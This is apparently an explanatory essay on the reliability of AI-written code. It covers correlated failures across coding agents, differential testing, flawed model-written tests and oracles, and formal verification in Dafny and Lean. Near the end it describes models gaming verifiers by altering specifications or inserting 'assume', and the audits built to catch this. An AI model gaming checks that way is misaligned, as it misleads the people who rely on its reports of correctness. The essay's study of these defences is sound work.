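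Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

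With voting, groups of three programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that authors can work in complete isolation and still write programs that fail together. Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input, θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. Two independent authors both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives

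$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the overlap that independent failures would produce. The variance can't be negative, so the true overlap is at least that large. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

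Adding programs to a majority vote helps only on inputs that fewer than half of all programs get wrong, and even then the failure rate can fall slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the developer wants a failure rate below one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed because some inputs are harder than others.

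A developer might do better by making the authors work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that one program from each method fails is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

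If the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. In the example above, if a second method had trouble only with a different 1% of inputs, the two programs would never fail together.

Mixing two methods, A and B, is never worse than the average of using A twice and using B twice, even when the covariance is positive, but it can be worse than using the better method twice. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and that mixing methods can raise the failure rate of majority votes among three programs. Experiments are needed to determine whether another model or another programming language counts as a different method in this sense.

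### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and with AI agents in place of students. They ran 23 models through five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

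| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but they also failed together more often than chance would predict. The pooled figures understate this overlap because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raises the number of shared failures expected by chance. The contrast is sharper within each language, where the expected counts were 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal, and the observed count was 419 for all three.

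Using a different language or coding tool did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different coding tools (55%), compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool (65%).

### The circle fault

Nearly all of this overlap comes from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points and compare its radius with the given radius. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points.

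If the three points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the smallest circle enclosing them is the circle through all three. If one angle is larger, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circle through all three reports that they don't.

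Ron and colleagues show the mistake in a Pascal program written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same mistake appeared in Python and Rust programs and in programs from several vendors. Codex was the only coding tool whose admitted programs never failed.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is about 0.38 on those inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. The fault is hard to find by random testing. Only about one input in 2,400 triggers it, so a program with the fault had a 92% chance of passing all 200 acceptance tests.

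Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem hard rather than ambiguous, because three points either fit inside a circle or don't. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs used a different method from the reference program, and the two methods gave different results in borderline cases because of limited precision. The students who compared cosines in 1986 had a similar problem.

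The researchers then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. Much of the drop in the average comes from the program with 10,469 failures, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Without that program, the average would fall from about 173 to 123, based on the published counts.

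Voting can't remove the circle fault when at least two of the three programs have it, which happens in 31% of groups. With five programs, the faulty ones would still be the majority in 27% of groups.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

A single specification with one dominant fault may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote in five languages and received three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers kept only the programs that passed all three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among them.

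Their main measure is the share of the possible gain that voting achieves:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here R is reliability, the probability of passing every test for a problem. For example, the share would be 40% if reliability were 80% for single programs, 95% for a vote among independent programs, and 86% for the actual vote.

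| Programs in the group | Share of gain, three programs | Share of gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model made by far the largest difference. Changing the prompt made very little, and even asking for an unconventional solution barely changed the structure of the code. A developer who asks one model for five versions with differently worded prompts will get much less from a vote than one who uses several models. The figure for different models may be somewhat low, because a group counted as having different models if it had at least two, even if several of its programs came from the same one.

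These percentages don't measure how alike the models are, because the calculation for independent programs treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even programs written independently would fall short of 100% when some tests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis of overlapping failures by separating ordinary inputs from edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases 72% did, so a second program is less independent on the inputs where developers are most likely to need it.

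The absolute gains were small, with average reliability rising from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. The choice of models mattered more than the number of programs. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, which is often true of panels of judges as well. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. None of the 12 models is among today's strongest, so the size of the gain may differ for current systems.

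Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. One problem was to determine which values on a grid were connected, and its 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A developer who looked only at the test results would have overestimated how diverse these programs were.

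### Using disagreement as a warning

Differential testing uses disagreements between programs to find faults, usually before release, whereas a majority vote settles them automatically. A developer runs several programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If each input has only one correct output, any difference means that at least one program is wrong, even if the developer doesn't know the correct output. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) applies this to programs sampled from a model and treats those that behave alike on many inputs as more likely to be correct.

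The amount of disagreement also sets a minimum for the error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence, I, as the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task give different outputs on a random input. Let ε be the probability that one such program is wrong on a random input. Whenever the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most 2ε. Therefore

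$$I \le 2\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{I}{2}$$

If two of a model's programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%. If they never disagree, the minimum is zero, but they could still both be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, and the researchers compared their outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where the programs made errors, disagreement between the programs revealed a fault in 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks.

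On tasks where no disagreement appeared, the programs still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with averages of 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement was therefore associated with fewer errors but did not guarantee correct outputs. Some of the remaining errors may come from vague task descriptions or faulty reference programs, a risk that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

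Generating more programs per task revealed more faults, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the figure only from 68% to 74%. If all the programs for a task make the same mistake, testing them on more inputs won't reveal it, but adding another program might, because it may not make that mistake.

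Differential testing is less useful when a task has several correct outputs, because two correct programs may disagree. Choosing the most common output can also select a wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out that correct programs can split their votes among several valid outputs while the faulty ones all agree. If 60% of programs are correct but divide evenly among three valid outputs, each valid output gets 20% of the votes and loses to a wrong output shared by the other 40%.

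For the circle fault, comparing the programs' outputs works better than taking a majority vote. In 5,406 of the groups of three that Ron and colleagues formed, at least two programs have the fault. In 4,590 of those groups, the third program does not have it, so its output differs from the other two on the 419 inputs. A vote would discard that output, but a developer who investigated the difference could find the mistake.

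Some older safety systems stop when their programs disagree, which works only where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to rely on backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red in the same situation.

In the remaining 816 groups, about 5% of the total, all three programs have the circle fault. They give the same wrong answer for all 419 inputs, so comparing their outputs does not expose the fault. A developer would need a correct result from another source, such as a hand-worked example with three points that lie almost on a line.

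## What does running model-written tests prove?

A test specifies the output a program should produce, so it can expose a mistake that all the programs share, which comparing them can't do. But developers often have a model write the tests as well as the code, and then the expected output may contain the same mistake. A passing test still looks like strong evidence because a real interpreter ran the program.

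### Input, execution and expected result

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. When a model writes the test, only the execution is external to the model. Running the test accurately shows whether the output matches the expected result, but not whether the expected result is right.

Software engineers call the difficulty of telling correct outputs from wrong ones the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

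If each input has only one correct output, a test can end in five ways:

| Program's output | Expected result | Test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Passes | Correct acceptance |
| Correct | Wrong | Fails | False rejection |
| Wrong | Correct | Fails | The test reveals the fault |
| Wrong | The same wrong output | Passes | False acceptance |
| Wrong | A different wrong output | Fails | Rejection for the wrong reason |

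The interpreter reports only "pass" or "fail", so its output doesn't show which of the two passes or three failures occurred. Researchers can tell them apart by running the same test on a faulty program and a corrected version of it, but a developer usually has only one program and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

### Where model-written tests go wrong

Most faulty tests have an acceptable input and a wrong expected result. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. In six of the benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had a bad input. In the seventh, none of the errors came from the input. This makes sense because a model has to solve the task to predict the output, but not to choose a reasonable input.

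GPT-4.1-nano is a small model, and stronger ones make fewer such errors, but the error rate can be very high on harder problems. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two other small models write tests for 114 programming-contest problems. They compared each test's expected result with the output of three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected result matched that output 28% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's matched 50% of the time. Each model wrote up to three tests per attempt, and all of them matched the accepted programs' shared output in only 2.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's attempts and 5% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

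Better inputs do not solve the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs that triggered faults selected for being hard to catch, along with explicit descriptions of the intended behavior. The resulting test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

### How a fault passes from code to tests

A model that sees faulty code may mistake the fault for intended behavior. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models Java code and an assertion (the line of a test that compares an output with the expected result) and asked whether the assertion was correct. When shown the full class, DeepSeek V3 recognized 55% of correct assertions if the code was correct, but only 39% if the researchers had planted a fault in it. The other three models' accuracy fell by 7 to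 14 percentage points.

The models also used names as clues to what the code was meant to do. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

The same problem appears when models write the tests. In one real fault, a Java method for comparing text wrongly treated "abc" as different from an editable text object containing the same letters, because the two objects had different types. A model wrote a test expecting "not equal" when given the faulty method and one expecting "equal" when given the corrected method.

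In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known faults. They call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one.

| Version the model saw | Tests that reveal the fault | Misguided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Faulty | 3.0% | 3.8% |

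When given faulty code, the models wrote more tests that required the faulty behavior than tests that revealed it. But on average, 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected version, because the two versions behave alike on most inputs. These tests neither require the fault nor reveal it. An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), found that faulty code in the prompt made tests worse, but it counted every test that passed on that code as misguided, including harmless ones like these.

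Models that wrote a larger share of fault-revealing tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72). This may be because a model that analyzes code well also accurately predicts what faulty code will do. A stronger test-writer may therefore need more safeguards against being misled by the code it is testing.

Hiding the faulty code from the model helped it write tests that revealed faults. Zhao and colleagues had the model describe the method's intended behavior and then write tests from that description alone. The average number of methods with at least one fault-revealing test rose from 45 to 73, but only to 52 when the faulty code stayed in the prompt beside the description. Some faults could still carry over because the model inferred the description from the faulty code.

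Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect using models the way developers commonly use coding assistants. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for three sets of Python tasks. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong outputs on at most half of the reference tests. They then asked for new tests both in the conversation that contained the faulty program and in a fresh session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

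Tests from the fresh session detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. In a separate comparison, adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the code improved detection by only 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not make up for having seen the code. Even vague task descriptions alone worked better than full descriptions with the code.

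Even the tests from the fresh session missed about three-quarters of the faults. Some tests probably never used an input that triggered the fault, and others may have been based on the same misunderstanding as the program, as in the leap-year example.

### Wrong tests can outlast the code change

Developers often keep tests to catch regressions, which are later changes that break working code. A test that expects faulty behavior will instead fail when someone fixes the fault, as the leap-year test would.

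Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, tracked model-written tests through the histories of three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in 145 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a project). They kept only faults that the project's existing tests missed but some test could detect. A model then wrote a test for each faulty version and revised it up to six times to get one that passed and ran the changed lines.

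Existing tools for generating regression tests often discard any test that still fails at the end of this process. A test that reveals the fault has to fail on the faulty code, so under this rule no accepted test can reveal it. The researchers therefore kept the failing tests to count them. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of all tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

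After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. The researchers also simulated faults accumulating in a project over time. In SciPy, an average of 20 of 23 accumulated faults still had a test enforcing them at the end. The three projects' own test suites caught only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults.

A developer who later fixes one of these faults will see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. Adding more tests of this kind would make the fault harder to remove. The experiment used planted faults and assumed that nobody reviewed the new tests, so the rates may differ in real projects.

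### Tests that reject correct programs

When a model writes a wrong expected result, it does not always match the faulty program's output, so a test can fail without having detected the fault. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, removed the assertions from developers' tests for 36 real Java faults and asked GPT-4o mini and StarCoder to replace them. When the prompt included the whole faulty class, 71% of the resulting tests failed on the faulty version, but only 54% of all the tests both failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. About a quarter of the tests that failed on the faulty version would therefore also have rejected the correct program.

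The published averages imply that only about 1% of tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one. This is much better than the other studies might suggest. The models had the developers' original test setup, including an input that exposed the fault, and the setup may have revealed what the code was supposed to do.

Models that write a whole test suite get less help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write suites from specifications of changes to open-source Python projects. They ran the suites on the developers' correct implementations and on wrong implementations that the same model had produced.

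| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | 95% interval for wrong programs | Projects with wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 1–29% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 43–93% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 23–78% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 67–98% | 20 |

GLM-5.2's test suites caught the most wrong programs, but they also rejected the correct program 58% of the time. Liang and colleagues explain that the detection rate is meaningless on its own because a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program. Fable 5's suites passed more correct programs than the other models' suites did, but missed 87% of the wrong ones.

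GPT-5.6's test suites failed to pass correct programs more often (70%) than they rejected wrong ones (51%). These rates are not directly comparable, because the figures for wrong programs come from only a few projects. If they were, a pass would be evidence that the program was wrong. Between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run, which may explain some of the failures to pass correct programs.

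A larger experiment in the same paper avoids the mismatch by using pairs of implementations, one correct and one wrong, written by the same model for the same request. Ten models reviewed each implementation and wrote their own tests for it. The reviewer's tests passed the correct implementation and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, with Claude Opus 5.5 having the highest rate. Almost all of the test suites ran, so tests that could not run do not explain the low rates.

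Both kinds of mistake cause trouble when an agent uses its own tests to decide whether it has finished, because it may break correct code or submit faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta also gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous ones. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake. Agents failed a request about twice as often when an earlier one had left the code broken.

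### What execution does settle

Tests can detect some faults without an expected result from the model. Barr and colleagues call the knowledge that exposes these faults an implicit oracle. For example, a memory error or sudden crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. A developer can therefore run a program on many random inputs and look for crashes without knowing any correct outputs. There are exceptions, because some programs are supposed to stop when they receive a bad input.

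A type error, such as adding a number to text, also appears when the program runs, though in Python only if the test reaches the faulty line. A timeout shows that the program exceeded its time limit on that input, but not whether it would eventually have finished.

Execution also corrects arithmetic errors. If a model says that 37 × 48 is 1,766, running the multiplication gives 1,776. But if the problem called for division, the interpreter will still multiply the numbers, and the result will be wrong. The same applies to code that uses a wrong formula, tax rate or calendar rule.

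The low detection rates in these studies mostly concern faults that running the code does not reveal by itself. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded crashing programs from their 2026 experiment, and Bodicoat and colleagues chose faults that only an assertion could expose. Running the code may catch many simpler faults earlier. The remaining faults include misunderstandings of the task, where the program runs normally and returns a plausible result.

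### Why high coverage is weak evidence

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't catch a fault in a line that never runs. But high coverage doesn't show that anyone compared the output with a correct result. The faulty leap-year test, for example, covers the function's only line of logic.

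In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written in a fresh session detected nearly twice as many faults as tests written after the faulty code, although average line coverage was between 95% and 99% for both. The number of tests did not explain the difference either. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to verify its own tests with the code in view, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but caught fewer faults than it did from the task description alone.

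Coverage is a better indicator of how well model-written tests find faults when the model saw correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analyzed more than 100,000 such tests. When the models saw corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage (the share of branches at a program's decision points that the tests execute) tended to detect more real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. When the models saw faulty code, the correlation was weak.

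This difference fits with models copying behavior from code. Tests written from correct code mostly expect correct outputs, so running more of the program gives them more chances to catch a later mistake. If the code is faulty, a test can run the faulty line and still miss the fault, because the model may have recorded the wrong output as the expected result. Even with correct code, coverage was a poor guide to which of a single model's test suites would catch a fault.

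Another common measure, the mutation score, has a similar weakness. To calculate it, developers make many small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions fail the tests. The method uses only tests that pass on the original program, so if that program is faulty, the tests that exposed the fault are discarded before scoring.

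## Where can a correct expected result come from?

A developer can take the expected results for a model's tests from a written specification, a trusted program, a general property of correct outputs, a formal statement, or tests that people wrote, instead of letting the model invent the results. These sources bring in knowledge from outside the generator, but that knowledge can still be wrong or incomplete.

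### Written specifications

A specification for the leap-year function might include the line "century years are leap years only if divisible by 400". A model that turns this line into a test still has to pick a century year and work out the answer, but it no longer has to remember the rule.

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured how much such rules help. Two Claude models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions that left out some edge cases. One description, for a function that keeps a number within a range, didn't say what should happen if the lower limit was above the upper one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. A hand-written test suite, hidden from all the models, determined which functions were wrong.

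| What the test-writer had | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 |
| Description, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Description, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Description, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| Description and rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| Description and rules, as a list with one test per rule | 30 |

The content of the rules mattered far more than the number of tests, although the sample was small, with 30 faulty programs from only five tasks. On nine of 18 tasks, repairs guided by rule-based tests produced more correct programs than repairs guided by edge-case tests, and on the other nine they produced the same number.

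The researchers wrote both the rules and the hidden tests, so the rules may have been unusually good at catching the faults. They also ran six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards. On those tasks, the rule-based tests caught every fault, while the edge-case tests caught 32%.

The quality of the rules limits the quality of the tests written from them. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 faults instead of 30. When they added a false rule that described the faulty behavior as correct, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was also on the list, but 15 of 87 tests now had a wrong expected result. Rules that a model derived from the description provided only part of the benefit, because the model mostly restated the ordinary cases.

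A test based on a correct rule can still miss the fault. One function split a list into chunks and was supposed to reject any chunk size below 1. The test-writer tried a size of 0, which already caused an error, and missed that the function accepted −1.

Everyday requirements are usually vaguer than these rules. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) took ten real faults from a Java library and described the correct behavior for each in plain business language. Five models then wrote code to compute the expected results without seeing the library's code. Their results agreed with a hand-built oracle between 66% (Mistral-7B) and 89% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. All five models were perfect on a time-zone fault but struggled with a rule that chose a number's type by counting its digits. This was a pilot study with older models, so the percentages are weak evidence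 about current ones.

### Trusted reference programs

A reference program supplies the expected results, so nobody has to work them out. A company replacing its payroll software can run the old and new programs on last year's data and compare the payslips. But to match, the new program has to reproduce the old one's mistakes, as Excel did when it copied Lotus 1-2-3's error of treating 1900 as a leap year.

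*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses reference programs to build tests for programming-contest problems. For each problem, it collects up to eight solutions written by people and runs them on the same generated inputs. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected results. GPT-4o supplies the inputs, either directly or by writing programs that generate them, but it doesn't supply the expected outputs. About a quarter of the problems need more than a simple text comparison, for example because the order of the output doesn't matter. GPT-4o also writes the function that compares outputs for these problems, so a mistake by the model can still make the comparison wrong.

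The researchers checked the tests against contest sites' official verdicts or official tests. The averages below give equal weight to four difficulty levels.

| Author of the programs | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| People | 7.0% | 20.9% |

The last column is not the false acceptance rate, which for GPT-4o's programs would be about 7% if half of them were correct and about 28% if 80% were.

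The choice of inputs made a large difference. When the tests used only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 58% of the 7B model's accepted programs were wrong, compared with 21% for the full set. The expected outputs came from human solutions in both cases. Many of the wrong programs produced correct output but ran too slowly, which small inputs don't reveal. For instance, a program that adds up path lengths in a tree may be fast on random trees but exceed the time limit on a long chain.

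Contest problems are also unusually likely to have reference programs, yet only 68% of the problems in the collection had one, and most new software has none. Two human solutions can also agree on a wrong output, as some written by Knight and Leveson's students did.

### Properties and metamorphic relations

A developer without a reference program may still know how correct outputs relate to one another. For example, sorting a shuffled list must give the same result as sorting the original. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation, because it links the output for one input to the output for a changed version of that input.

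Let f be the correct function, p the program under test, and T a change to the input that should not affect the output, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x. Then

$$p(T(x)) \neq p(x) \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) \neq f(x) \;\text{ or }\; p(T(x)) \neq f(T(x))$$

As in differential testing, a difference proves that at least one output is wrong, but two equal outputs may both be wrong. This faulty sorting function is an example:

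```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Converting the list to a set removes duplicates, so the function turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]`. It returns the same result for every shuffled version of the list, so it passes the test. It also passes a check that the output is in ascending order, but fails a check that every number appears as often in the output as in the input. Only one output can pass both of these checks, so together they fully define sorting for a list of numbers, but few real tasks have such a short complete description.

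A well-chosen relation can expose a mistake that many programs share, such as the circle fault in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Any circle that contains the three corners of a triangle also contains every point inside the triangle, so three points that fit inside a circle still fit after one of them moves to a point inside their triangle. The faulty programs correctly report that (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5) fit inside a circle of radius 6. But when the third point moves to (5, 1), which is inside the original triangle, they report that the points don't fit. The two answers contradict each other, which reveals the fault without a reference program.

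However, someone has to think of a relation that is true and that exposes the error. A year and the one 400 years later must give the same answer, but the faulty leap-year function passes this test because 400 is divisible by 4. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year might generate a test that requires the same answer for any two years four years apart. The faulty function passes that test too, while a correct function fails it for 1896 and 1900.

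Haeri and Ghelichi also had a model write general properties from the descriptions and check them on random inputs. These tests caught 28 of the 30 faults, almost as many as the rule-based tests. But 2 of the 15 property sets rejected the correct reference program because they required the Roman numeral "IIII" to cause an error, a rule that was not in the specification.

### Program verifiers

Tests can check only some inputs. A program verifier, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny, tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The specification includes postconditions, which are statements that must be true when the program finishes. The verifier turns the code and specification into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. A successful proof still covers only what the specification states.

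The following Dafny program is supposed to return the largest number in a list. It adapts an example from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. Zero satisfies it, so Dafny accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A useful postcondition would require the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger. A specification can also be wrong rather than weak. If it defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, Dafny will prove the faulty leap-year function correct for all years.

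Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so being "verified" did not show that they were correct. The missing postconditions are not evidence that the model was avoiding hard proofs, because the earlier system's example prompt had none either. That system relied on checks that run later. The researchers' own system required every component to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

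Most bad specifications are less obvious than a missing postcondition. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failed outputs from a small model trained to write Dafny and found that the specification was too weak in 60 and trivial in only 4. People also write faulty specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, all of which let an incorrect program pass. A more capable model may not solve the problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking software accepted, without a matching improvement in how well those specifications captured the requirement.

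A model that writes both the code and the proof can also get a program accepted by changing what it has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) added an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and rejects any change. It also checks for commands that tell the verifier to accept something without proof, such as Dafny's `assume`. A partial proof of the original specification scores higher than a complete proof of an altered one, and a submission that assumes what it should prove scores lowest.

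The audit keeps the specification fixed but doesn't show whether it is correct. In one experiment, for each real software issue, a model had to write a fix and a separate, verified program that captured the required behavior. At best, 88.1% of these programs passed both the verifier and the audit, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's withheld tests. Wrong specifications are only one possible reason for the gap, since the verifier never checked the fixes themselves and some of the withheld tests may have been faulty.

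### Proof checkers and mistranslated statements

Mathematicians face the same problem with Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. The kernel confirms that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but someone has to translate the theorem into that statement correctly.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false because a function on the empty set has no maximum. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". In the correct theorem, there is a point x where the function's value is at least as large as its value at every point y. In the reversed version, for every y there is an x where the value is at least as large as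 the value at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. A prover could get full credit for this version without proving anything about maxima.

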